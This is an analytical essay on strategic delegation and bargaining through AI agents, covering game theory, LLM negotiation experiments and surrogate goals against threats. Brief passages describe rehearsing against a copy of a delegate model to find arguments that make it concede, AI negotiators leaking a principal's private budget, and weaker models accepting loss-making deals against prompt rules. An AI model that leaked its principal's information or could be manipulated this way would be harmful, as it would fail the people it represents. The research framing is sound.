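Seeing the contract is of little use to the proposer if the responder and her delegate can change it. Suppose he reads the tough contract and offers 10 anyway. The responder and delegate get nothing if they stick to the contract, but they could agree to accept the 10 and give the delegate 3, which leaves the responder with 7. Both gain, so neither has reason to insist on the original terms.

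The proposer can predict this and offer only 1. The responder and her delegate will accept it, but they have to share it, so she ends up with slightly less than if she had bargained in person. If she and the delegate can secretly rewrite the contract before the proposer makes an offer, the version he read may no longer describe the delegate's incentives, and he again has to guess what they are.

Schelling's house buyer, who has bet a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000, has the same problem. If the seller holds out for $17,000, the buyer can offer the third party $1,000 to cancel the bet. The third party gets $1,000 instead of nothing, and the buyer still gains $2,000, since the house is worth $20,000 to him.

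Making renegotiation expensive may not help the responder. If rewriting the contract costs 30 in legal fees, the proposer can offer 31, and the responder and her delegate will pay the lawyers and have 1 left to share. The proposer offers more than before, but the lawyers get the difference. He does as well by meeting the delegate's original demand only when rewriting costs at least 79.

Making renegotiation impossible works better, as with Schelling's board that could not meet again for several months. But the proposer may not be sure that it is impossible. If he thinks the responder will fail to rewrite the contract with probability *f*, an offer of 1 is worth 99(1 − *f*) to him, so *f* has to be about 80% before he offers 80. He needs the same confidence as when he couldn't see the contract. Whatever the source of his doubt, his choice depends on how likely he thinks the delegate is to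 refuse a low offer when it arrives.

Koçkesen and Ok accordingly limit their conclusion about hidden contracts to settings where renegotiation is costly or limited.

### How people treat delegates

*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested delegation in an ultimatum game with human players. Proposers received a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment can't explain this, since proposers make take-it-or-leave-it offers even without a delegate. *Delegated Trust* (Fershtman, 2007) suggests that responders may accept a harsh offer more easily when it comes from a third party, and that they may hesitate to punish a greedy proposer if refusing would also hurt the delegate.

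Responders could also gain a strategic advantage by using a delegate, according to Fershtman. But when the proposer could not observe the delegation, the responder's share fell. Fershtman and Gneezy attribute this to proposers who expected a delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer, whereas forward induction would have led them to expect a less willing one. This suggests that a principal shouldn't count on others to infer that its delegate will be less willing to accept tough offers, though it is not a direct test of Koçkesen and Ok's theorem, which relies on the responder's free choice to pay for a delegate.

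Delegates may also care about things their contracts leave out. Fershtman examined this in a trust game with economics students at Tel Aviv University. One player started with 100 points and could send some to a second player. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the second player decided how much to return. In other versions, an agent paid a flat wage of 100 points made this decision.

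Second players returned 49 points on average when they decided for themselves, while agents with no stated allegiance returned 112.5. The senders had not sent significantly more to the agents, so the difference came mainly from the agents being more generous with somebody else's points. Fershtman also told some agents that they represented the sender and others that they represented the second player. The agents' pay didn't depend on the result, and the amounts the two groups returned did not differ significantly. The samples were small, with 10 observations without agents and 15 with neutral ones, and Fershtman describes the results as mainly negative.

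### When both sides can read each other's program

Suppose instead that each side can see exactly how the other's delegate will behave, and nobody can change a delegate afterwards. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats a delegate with an irreversible instruction as a commitment device, and distinguishes simple commitments from conditional ones. Computer programs suit conditional commitments because one program can take another's source code as input. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action, and neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

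In the game where each delegate asks for 60 or 40, both principals could submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, ask for 40. Otherwise, ask for 60.*

The two programs recognise each other, both demand 40, and each side gets 50. If one principal submits anything else, that principal faces a demand of 60 and can get at most 40. This makes the even split an equilibrium, which it was not in the original game.

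Programs like this can support many other outcomes, as long as each side gets at least 40, the most it could secure in this game against an opponent trying to keep its payoff down. The two unequal agreements meet this condition. So does a wasteful arrangement in which the programs use a shared random number to split evenly nine times in ten and deliberately collide the rest of the time, which gives each side 45. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai had already obtained a partial version for delegates with visible contracts. In 2010, Kalai and colleagues published a commitment folk theorem in which each player can also decline to commit.

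A folk theorem shows which outcomes can be equilibria, but it gives the players no way to choose among them. Suppose the first principal submits a program that always asks for 60, hoping that the second will give way, while the second submits the even-split program above. The second program detects that the other program is different and also asks for 60. Both principals get nothing, even though each program could be read in full. The principals now face the equilibrium selection problem when choosing programs instead of demands, just as they faced it when choosing disagreement payoffs. DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation programs are designed to limit the damage from such clashes.

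Conditional commitments can also become circular. If two contracts depend on each other, someone has to ensure that both have a definite meaning. Szentes (2009), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, lets principals write contracts that depend on other principals' contracts, but requires every contract to be expressible in a formal language. He finds that equilibrium contracts generally restrict a principal to a set of actions rather than a single one. A principal that wants to respond to others' commitments may therefore have to leave more than one action open to itself.

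### What a counterpart could check about an AI delegate

An AI delegate built on a modern language model is software, but its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights as well as on code that a person can read. This makes bargaining through such delegates less like program equilibrium than it might seem. A counterpart could examine several things about a delegate, and each would answer a different question.

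| What the counterpart examines | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | What the principal asked the delegate to do | Whether the principal gave other instructions, and whether the model follows this one |
| The code around the model | Fixed limits, such as a rule that blocks acceptance of less than 80 | Whether this code is in use, and what the model does within the limits |
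| The model's weights | How a copy behaves in trial negotiations | How it behaves in situations that nobody tried |
| A third party's attestation | That a particular model, prompt and program are running | What the model will do, and whether the third party is reliable |
| The track record | What the delegate did in earlier deals | Whether the principal has changed it since, and how it acts when more is at stake |

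The strongest evidence would combine several of these. An attestation that a program is running, together with code that blocks any deal below 80, would come close to an irreversible instruction. The counterpart would still learn little about how the model handles anything the code does not cover. Handing over the weights would reveal more, but the counterpart could then rehearse the negotiation against a copy and look for arguments that get the model to accept less.

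Renegotiation is in one respect a bigger problem with AI delegates than with human ones, because the owner of an AI system can usually edit the prompt or replace the model without offering it anything. The responder in the ultimatum game had to offer her delegate a share of the 10 to tear up the contract. A counterpart would therefore want evidence of the AI delegate's current instructions and evidence that the owner can't intervene until the talks are over.

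Checking an objective is harder still, because the model may not have the objective its developers tried to give it. Suppose a firm trains a model in practice negotiations over 100 and rewards it for holding out for 80. The model could learn to refuse anything under 80, to ask for four fifths of whatever is available, or to turn down the first few offers. These rules may produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour in a deal worth 1,000. Testing with other amounts would help distinguish them, but the firm and the counterpart can test only for differences they think of.

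A principal can avoid part of this problem by limiting what its delegate can do, whatever the delegate wants. In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2026) study a principal who cannot deal with the counterpart directly but can restrict the menus of contracts that her delegate may offer. The counterpart picks a contract from the menu or walks away. Thereze and Vaidya point out that the counterpart can audit the delegate, because he chooses the outcome directly and would notice any deviation.

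The delegate has private information and interests of its own. In one application, a purchasing division knows how useful a product is to its organisation but tends to spend too much. The organisation does best to cap the division's expected spending and give it full freedom below the cap. But if the delegate and the counterpart jointly own an asset, no restriction on the menus can ensure, without an outside subsidy, that the asset goes to whoever values it more. A principal who could deal with both directly could ensure this if their ownership shares were similar enough.

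Code outside a language model could enforce a menu like the one in Thereze and Vaidya's model, which is not about AI. The counterpart would then need to verify the code rather than the language model's motives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's promises about actions have a similar advantage, because others can check them against what a player does.

### Failures of alignment and failures of cooperation

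Two agents can serve their principals faithfully and still end up with nothing. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood) therefore distinguishes problems of control, in which an agent fails to act as its principal would like, from problems of cooperation, in which the agents do badly together. Either kind of problem can result from the agents' goals (alignment) or their competence (capabilities).

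In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, with a payoff of 6, and a seafront road, with a payoff of 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the seafront. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. This is a failure of cooperation, because they would have averaged 4 if one had taken the seafront. It would be a failure of control if a passenger wanted to see the sea but the car took the motorway because it gave more weight to speed.

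Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment between a principal and its agent by putting both sets of payoffs on a common scale and then measuring the distance between them. They rescale the payoffs because adding a constant to someone's payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change that person's preferences. An alignment score of 1 means identical preferences and 0 means opposite ones.

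A delegate can score low on this measure because its principal deliberately changed its payoffs, even when the change benefits the principal. Suppose the first principal in the 60-or-40 game tells its delegate to treat breakdown as worth 45 instead of 0, which makes asking for 60 the delegate's dominant action. On the scale that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, the delegate's alignment with its principal falls from 1 to about 0.54. But if the other side sees the change and gives way, the principal gets 60, the most it can get. Sourbut and colleagues do not focus on how principals respond to one another's choice of agents. To find out whether training succeeded, a principal that modifies payoffs should compare the delegate's preferences with the payoffs it assigned, not with its own payoffs.

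Sourbut and colleagues prove that good control of each agent does not guarantee good outcomes for the principals. In some two-player games, both agents have exactly their principals' preferences and respond perfectly to each other, yet the only equilibrium loses almost all of the possible welfare. They also derive an upper limit on the principals' welfare loss, based on how well each agent is aligned with its principal and on the agents' individual and collective capabilities. In small random games, they varied one of these measures at a time and held the rest at 0.9. The principals did better on average as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capabilities. They attribute this difference to the ease of coordinating when there are few outcomes.

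Welfare here means the average of the players' payoffs. In the 60-or-40 game, every agreement gives an average of 50, so perfectly aligned and cooperative delegates would avoid breakdown but could still settle on any of the three divisions. A principal that assigns payoffs to win a larger share is competing over the division, which this average does not measure.

Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate their measures from samples of outcomes in 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capabilities, because an observer who sees only what the agents did may never see the better or worse outcomes they could have reached. But the method assumes the observer knows how much each observed outcome is worth to both the agents and the principals, whereas a counterpart in a negotiation sees only offers and replies. If an AI delegate refuses 79, it may have been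 told to hold out for 80, or it may have wrongly expected a better offer.

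## Evidence from AI agents that negotiate for people

A counterpart that can't see a delegate's objective may still react to it if the two sides interact often enough. Online advertisers, for example, give software figures such as the value of a click to them, and it bids for them in repeated auctions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study whether users should give such software their true payoffs.

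In their model, each user reports payoffs to a learning agent once, and the agents then play the same game many times. Each agent minimises regret, which is the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned by using its best single action throughout. It therefore shifts towards actions that would have earned high payoffs against the other agent's past play. It has no access to the other user's report, and it never tries to punish or reward the other agent.

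One of their examples works like the market in which two owners rewarded their managers for sales. The price is 1 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both users report this cost truthfully, each agent's average output settles at 1/6, the price is 2/3 and each firm's profit is 1/36.

Suppose the first user reports a cost of 3/8. That user's agent produces more, and the other agent learns to produce less. Outputs settle at 1/4 and 1/8, and the price falls to 5/8. At its true cost, the first firm earns 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32. But the second user can misreport too. In the equilibrium between the users, both report 2/5 and each firm earns 1/50. Like the two owners, both users end up worse off than if they had told the truth.

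The distortion raised an owner's profit only if the managers could see each other's contracts. Learning agents don't need to see what the other user reported, because they respond to each other's output. The first user could still gain by going back to reporting its true cost, but only until the rival's agent learned to produce more again.

The same reasoning applies to the game in which each side asks for 60 or 40. If one user tells its agent that breakdown is worth 45, the agent learns to ask for 60 every time, and the other agent learns to ask for 40. If both users do this, both agents ask for 60 in every round. Each agent records a payoff of 45 and has no reason to change, while the users get nothing.

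Misreporting can benefit both users or leave their payoffs unchanged. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, a user has a dominant action that yields 2 under truthful reporting. The user can get close to 3 by reporting payoffs that lead its agent to play the other action more often, and the second user also does better. In games like matching pennies, where one side wants to match and the other wants to differ, each user can gain if only that user misreports, but in equilibrium both get the same payoffs as under truthful reporting.

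Kolumbus and Nisan applied the model to auctions in a companion paper. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and a person bidding directly does best to bid their true value, but users of learning agents have an incentive to misreport their values. In a first-price auction, where people normally bid less than their true value, users do best to tell their agents the truth.

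These results are mostly proofs about long-run averages, and Kolumbus and Nisan chose games in which those averages are predictable. Their matching-pennies simulation ran for 50,000 rounds. A delegate that negotiates one lease has no such history from which the other side could learn its objective.

### An assigned level of patience

Most experiments with language models study separate negotiations, in which a delegate's success can have several causes. Suppose one AI agent buys a used bicycle for $50 and another pays $60 for the same one. The first agent's principal may have given it a tougher objective by telling it to pay no more than $50. Or both agents may have had the same instructions, and the first bargained better. Or the seller's agent may have revealed to the first buyer that it would accept $50. Only the first explanation involves modified payoffs, and it counts as strategic delegation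 only if the seller gave way because of the buyer's objective.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) directly varied part of the assigned objective. They ran 9,840 negotiations between language models acting as a buyer and a seller. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (averaging 80 units) or low (averaging 40). The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they don't agree within ten rounds.

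In the main experiments, each agent's goal, set in its prompt, is to maximise its profit multiplied by a discount factor once for every round after the first. With a factor of 0.9, a profit of 1,000 counts as 900 in round two and 810 in round three. With a factor of 0.4, it counts as 400 and then 160. A higher factor makes the agent more patient, and in theory a more patient bargainer gets a larger share.

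Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. In 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, the more patient side got more of the surplus. Buyers received 40.2% when their discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, and 70.9% when the factors were reversed. The game's equilibrium predicts a much wider gap, with about 13% for the impatient buyer and 91% for the patient one.

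In Liang and Xu's analysis, all the factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, or about 14% of the total.

They then asked whether a principal should tell its agent truthfully how patient the principal is. Waiting makes a deal worth less to the principal, but the principal can put any discount factor in the prompt. They compared discount factors of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 in the prompt, while the other side's agent kept 0.9. The table shows how many of the nine models did best on average with each kind of prompt.

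| Principal's real discount factor | Role | True value best | Higher value best | Lower value best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 4 | Not tested | 5 |
| 0.9 | Seller | 9 | Not tested | 0 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.7 | Seller | 2 | 7 | 0 |

The last row fits strategic delegation best. A seller that loses 30% of its profit with each round of delay usually did better with an agent that acted as if it lost only 10%. The first row is harder to reconcile with the theory, because five models did better as buyers when their prompts made them less patient than their principals. Less patient buyers tended to agree sooner, which may explain part of this, since the principal loses money with every extra round.

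The size of these gains is uncertain. With a real factor of 0.9, the best prompt in each condition earned buyers an average of about 75 more units of profit than the truthful prompt, and sellers about 18 more. The total surplus is about 2,160 when demand is high and 960 when it is low. Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, with 15 negotiations per setting, so chance alone would have produced some apparent gain. Their statistical tests rule out the setting having no effect, but a principal that has to choose a setting in advance would probably gain less.

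Each agent in this experiment can see part of the other's assigned objective, because both prompts include both discount factors. The seller's prompt presents the buyer's factor as a fact, so the seller has no reason to suspect that the buyer's principal chose it strategically. Liang and Xu never ran a version with discounting in which one side's factor was hidden from the other, so we can't tell from their results how much of a patient agent's advantage came from its own persistence and how much from the other side giving way because it knew the agent was patient. They also left open what happens when both principals choose their prompts strategically, the case in which Kolumbus and Nisan's two firms both lost money.

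### Better bargaining with the same objective

Liang and Xu also found large differences between models with the same objective. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35.2% of the surplus. When the models swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52.3% as the buyer. GPT-5.2 earned an average profit of $931 as a seller, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini, partly because it held out for longer. The other side could easily mistake this for a tougher assigned objective.

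A more capable model did not always win a larger share against a model from another company. Qwen3-Max, one of the most capable models in the experiment, kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Pro. When two copies of Qwen3-Max negotiated, the buyer got 91.4%. A principal that tested its delegate only against a copy could conclude that Qwen3-Max was an excellent buyer, even though much of the result came from its weakness as a seller.

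The weakest models sometimes failed to follow their assigned objective. Every prompt included an instruction not to accept a deal that would lose money. In 36.2% of the negotiations between copies of GPT-4o-mini, at least one side accepted such a deal, while the three most capable models never did so in the same experiment. Most of these errors came from buyers who overestimated their revenue. A minimum profit written into a prompt is therefore a poor commitment if the model can't calculate its profit reliably, even when the other side can read the prompt.

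Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some evidence from trades in real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents traded for them on Slack without further human involvement. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but the employees exchanged goods based on only one, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. The agents in that version made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

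In two of the other versions, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average. Anthropic estimated that Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying, based on the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four versions. These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. Anthropic assigned the models at random and kept each person's instructions the same, so the differences reflect bargaining ability rather than assigned objectives.

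Some participants had asked their agents to bargain hard. Sellers who did this received about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on sale prices. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay significantly less either. An asking price may change what an agent will accept, but an instruction about tone doesn't necessarily do so. However, participants chose their own instructions and prices, and people may ask more for better goods, so these results can't show what would happen if the same seller raised the asking price.

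Participants mostly failed to notice when they had the weaker model. They rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05 on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A principal could similarly struggle to judge whether a change to its delegate's payoffs had helped.

The traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and each had a budget of $100. Companies that negotiate as part of their business may behave differently. Liang and Xu report that Walmart has used AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers, but they did not measure how those negotiations turned out.

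### Different people, different instructions

People who use the same model can still get very different results. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for AI buyers and sellers, and compared the results with negotiations between humans in the same setting. Outcomes varied at least as much among the agents as among the humans, contrary to predictions that delegation would make outcomes more alike. When the researchers matched agents with different counterparts, an agent's results depended on who had written its instructions, often more than on the information or code the agents shared.

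Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for a person's ability to get an AI agent to pursue their objectives. Differences in this ability make it harder to tell why one person's agent wins more than another's. That person may have wanted a tougher deal, or may have explained an ordinary objective more clearly. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving every participant the same payoffs and comparing how well their agents pursue them.

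Vaccaro and colleagues held an open competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for AI agents, which then carried out 182,812 negotiations. According to Liang and Xu, prompt strategy had a major influence on the results, and a warm style of language helped. Liang and Xu tested the role of language by running 2,160 negotiations in which agents could exchange only numbers. This restriction raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini and lowered it for some Gemini models. The broad differences between companies' models remained, so language alone can't explain them.

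Principals can also change results by intervening during a negotiation. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, studied 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew how much each colour was worth to them but not to the others. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from a system built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It suggested moves as an adviser, commented on the player's own ideas as a coach, and acted for the player as a delegate. Players decided privately on each turn whether to use the help.

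Players liked the adviser best, with 44% preferring it and 19% preferring the delegate. But access to the delegate was the only form of help that significantly increased a group's total gains. The AI's proposals created more value than the players' own in all three games, but players often changed or ignored what the adviser and coach suggested.

The delegates' proposals also increased the gains of players who weren't using AI, by 21.6%, so the delegates did not win by taking more from the other players. This is evidence of skill at finding good trades, but it gives little indication of whether a tougher objective would win a larger share. A player could also take back control on any turn without the others knowing, so using a delegate did not commit anyone to refusing a low offer.

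### Agents that give away too much

A delegate can lose a negotiation by answering a question honestly. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease requirements while negotiating a rental. They built a benchmark of 10,298 examples about protecting private information or resisting misleading claims, and used it to train three smaller models.

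For the examples about private information, they score each reply for the progress it makes on the task, *U*, and for how much private information it gives away, *L*. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The reward is

*U* − 0.5*L*.

More sensitive facts have more weight in *L*. Suppose a renter's maximum budget has a weight of 3 and their moving date has a weight of 1. A reply that makes full progress but reveals the budget has *L* = 3/4 and a reward of 0.625. A reply that reveals neither fact and scores 0.67 for progress has a reward of 0.67, so training slightly favours it. Refusing to discuss the rental at all gives a reward of 0.

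Huang and colleagues measure what a reply gives away by having another language model play the landlord and try to infer the renter's private information from the conversation. Training reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in the two models with 8 billion parameters, and progress on the task improved by up to 11 points. But the opposing model did not learn during training, and these leakage figures come from single replies. A landlord who adapts their questions over a long conversation might still find out more.

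The trained agents may get better deals even though their principals' payoffs are unchanged. An experiment that compares a tough objective with a lenient one therefore needs to measure what the agents reveal. If the tough prompt also makes an agent say less about its principal's budget, the result could come from secrecy rather than from the objective.

An agent's offers can reveal information even when it says nothing else. When buyers in Liang and Xu's experiment made the first offer, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand asked for 41.6, so a seller could usually tell them apart immediately. The two types also make different offers in the equilibrium when the buyer opens, so revealing their demand this way wasn't necessarily a mistake.

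Strategic delegation complicates what an agent should keep secret. A seller whose delegate will refuse anything below 80 wants the buyer to know this, but doesn't want the buyer to learn that the seller would personally accept 30. In Huang and colleagues' framework, the seller could mark the delegate's minimum as safe to disclose and the seller's own minimum as private. An agent trained to keep both secret would protect the seller's true payoffs, but it would also hide the commitment meant to change the buyer's offer.

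## Surrogate goals as a way to redirect threats

A principal may worry more about what happens when its delegate refuses a threat than about what the delegate concedes. A surrogate goal addresses the first worry. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Alice wants Bob's business out of the local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking it unless he withdraws. Bob's AI delegate decides how to respond. If the delegate refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she has spent $100 and Bob's business suffers.

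Bob can prepare for this by telling his delegate to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as Alice spending $100 on the advertisements. The mechanism has five steps:

1. Alice has a default threat, the one she would make if Bob did nothing special. Here it is the threat to run the advertisements, which would cost her $100 and hurt Bob.
2. Bob picks a substitute that would cost Alice the same but do him no harm, such as burning $100. A threat to do this is a surrogate threat, and preventing it becomes the delegate's surrogate goal.
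3. The delegate responds to both threats in the same way. If it would give in to the default threat 70% of the time, it also gives in to the surrogate threat 70% of the time.
4. Alice learns this and switches to the surrogate threat, which is as likely to succeed and costs her no more.
5. If the delegate refuses, Alice burns $100 and Bob loses nothing.

Bob may still lose his market, because the delegate gives in as often as before, but Baumann notes that a principal can combine a surrogate goal with other defences.

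### What Alice and Bob can expect

Suppose Alice demands an asset worth 50 to either side. Carrying out her threat would cost her 10 and cost Bob 200. Bob's delegate gives in 70% of the time, and Alice always carries out her threat if it refuses. Alice then expects

0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 10 = 32,

while Bob expects

−0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 200 = −95.

Bob expects to lose 95, and 60 of that comes from the times his delegate refuses. If Alice switches to a surrogate threat, he no longer loses that 60, so his expected loss falls to 35. Her expected payoff is still 32.

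Whether Alice switches to surrogate threats depends on how the delegate responds to them. If it gives in with probability *g*, she expects 50*g* − 10(1 − *g*) = 60*g* − 10 from making one, compared with the 32 she can get from the default threat.

| How often the delegate yields to surrogate threats | What Alice expects from a surrogate threat | What she does | What Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
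| 60% | 26 | Returns to the default threat | −95 |
| 70% | 32 | Has no reason to prefer either | −35 if she switches |
| 80% | 38 | Makes the surrogate threat | −40 |

Bob loses 5 if his delegate yields 10 percentage points too often, but 60 if it yields 10 percentage points too rarely, because Alice then goes back to threatening his business. Yielding too rarely is an easy mistake for a delegate that understands the arrangement, since it knows that refusing a surrogate threat can't directly hurt Bob.

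The example assumes that Alice always follows through, even though by then she has nothing to win and loses 10 by doing so. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, explains how such a threat can still be credible. Alice might benefit on balance from carrying it out, perhaps because a reputation for following through will help her later, and Bob can't tell whether she would. He loses 200 if she carries out the threat and the asset, worth 50, if he gives in, so he does best to give in if the chance that she would benefit is above 25%. A surrogate threat would then have to be as good for Alice's reputation as the default threat, or she would have a reason not to switch.

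### Giving Alice a reason to switch

If the delegate yields to surrogate threats exactly 70% of the time, Alice might still choose the default threat. Bob could have his delegate yield to surrogate threats slightly more often. At 71%, Alice expects 32.6 and Bob expects −35.5. He could instead pick a surrogate threat that makes Alice lose slightly less when she carries it out, as the Effective Altruism Foundation proposes in its research agenda on cooperation and conflict. If burning 9 affects the delegate as much as a default threat that makes her lose 10, Alice expects 32.3 and Bob still expects −35. The surrogate threat is then never worse for her than the default threat, and it is better whenever the delegate refuses.

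DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a more exact condition, based on joint work at the Center on Long-Term Risk. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would reduce the threatener's payoff α times as much to carry out. If α is only just above 1, DiGiovanni calls the policy concession-equivalent. The target needs only a policy of responding to threats in this way, not new preferences in general.

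With α = 1.25, for example, the delegate responds to a threat to burn 8 as it would to a default threat that costs Alice 10. It yields 70% of the time, and Alice's expected payoff is 35 − 2.4 = 32.6.

A target might choose a higher α if the threatener doubts that it will respond as promised. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob is bluffing and that his delegate will refuse every surrogate threat. With α = 1, the slightest doubt makes the default threat better for her. With α = 1.25, threatening to burn 8 is better only if she is at least 98.5% sure that Bob isn't bluffing. But she could also threaten to burn the full 10, which the delegate would treat like a default threat costing 12.5. If the delegate yields to such a threat 80% of the time, she needs to be only 87.5% sure.

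Oesterheld and colleagues mention that making the delegate less likely to give in to default threats would also break the tie. If it gives in to them only 65% of the time, Alice expects 29 from a default threat and prefers the surrogate threat. However, a threatener who doesn't understand surrogate goals may make the default threat anyway. Bob then expects −102.5 instead of −95, because his delegate refuses more often.

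With a concession-equivalent policy, Alice gains slightly and Bob gains a lot, regardless of what she demands or how often his delegate would have refused. DiGiovanni therefore treats the policy as an approximate safe Pareto improvement, provided neither side starts to bargain harder.

### Refusing every threat, or paying Alice to stay away

Bob could instead commit his delegate to refuse all threats, or offer Alice a fixed payment to leave him alone.

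| Bob's policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Yield to default threats 70% of the time | 32 | −95 |
| Add a surrogate goal, and Alice switches | 32 | −35 |
| Refuse every threat, and Alice makes none | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse every threat, but Alice makes the default threat anyway | −10 | −200 |
| Pay Alice 33 to stay away | 33 | −33 |

Refusing works best for Bob if Alice believes him, but it is much riskier because she might not believe his commitment or might already have committed to her threat. If the chance of her threatening him anyway is above 17.5%, Bob does better with the surrogate goal. Alice also has a reason to resist his refusal, since she loses the 32 she would otherwise expect. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying measures that hurt threateners, so that any retaliation is aimed at the surrogate.

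The payment is slightly better for both sides than the surrogate goal, because Alice never wastes 10 on carrying out a threat. But Bob can easily misjudge the sum, a risk he avoids with a surrogate goal. Alice turns down an offer of 25, and if she never intended to threaten him, he gives away 33 for nothing.

### Threatener-neutrality

Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-neutral if it leaves threats as attractive as before, threatener-friendly if it makes them more attractive, and threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive. He argues that a surrogate goal should be as close to neutral as possible.

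A hostile surrogate goal may provoke punishment from threateners who want to discourage people from adopting one. Burning money doesn't matter to Bob while he is still deciding whether to give his delegate the surrogate goal, so threateners would have to punish him by harming his business.

A friendly surrogate attracts threats that nobody would otherwise have made. Suppose Alice has to spend 35 before she can threaten Bob. If his delegate yields 70% of the time, she expects to get back only 32, so she doesn't threaten him. If it yields to surrogate threats 80% of the time, she expects to get back 38, so she does. Bob now expects to lose 40, when he would otherwise have lost nothing.

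Neutrality is hard to maintain because the difficulty of threatening each goal changes. Baumann's platinum sphere might become easy to make if mining improves, or hard if industry uses up the platinum. He recommends a surrogate whose vulnerability rises and falls with that of the original goal. A principal could also use what he calls a surrogate goal function, which selects a different surrogate for each set of circumstances.

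Burning money avoids the problem with platinum, but the amount burned still has to match the net cost of the default threat. If Alice's advertisements would cost $100 and bring her $40 in extra profit, their net cost is only $60, so a threat to burn $100 is a poor substitute.

Bob may not know about the extra profit, a problem of private information that Baumann describes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. He may think the surrogate is the better target for Alice, but she knows her own costs and may prefer to threaten his business. Bob can allow for such errors by making the surrogate a more attractive target, but this weakens his bargaining position.

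In his 2019 model of private information, Baumann calculates both effects. Suppose Alice knows exactly what each threat would cost her to carry out. Bob knows only that each cost follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the surrogate is cheaper by μ on average. Alice threatens whichever goal is cheaper. Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution to estimate how much more Bob then concedes. If the threat is fully credible, each unit that Alice saves by threatening the surrogate raises Bob's concession by half a unit. Baumann's formulas give these results:

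| How much cheaper the surrogate is on average (μ) | Chance that Alice threatens the surrogate | Bob's expected extra concession |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

Bob can't have both a high chance of redirecting the threat and a negligible bargaining loss. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends mostly on how much harm the default threat would do. If there is a 5% chance that Alice will end up carrying out a threat that does Bob 200 units of harm, a surrogate with μ = 2 reduces his expected harm by 9.2, for a concession of about 1. If the threat would do only 10 units of harm, the reduction would be less than 0.5 for the same concession.

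Alice may also be uncertain about Bob. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann (2019) supposes that each goal has a degree of vulnerability to threats, which the threatener can only estimate. In one example, a threatener who targets a goal with vulnerability *x* gets a payoff of 1 − 1/*x*. This threatener badly wants to avoid targets that are almost invulnerable, and gains little from extra vulnerability once *x* is high.

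Suppose Alice knows that Bob's original goal has a vulnerability of 4, so threatening it gives her a payoff of 0.75. She thinks the surrogate's vulnerability is equally likely to be 1 or 8. Its average of 4.5 is higher, but her expected payoff from threatening it is only 0.44. If the higher value is always eight times the lower one, Bob would have to raise the two values to 2.25 and 18 before she was willing to threaten the surrogate instead. The average would then be about 10, which could severely reduce Bob's bargaining power.

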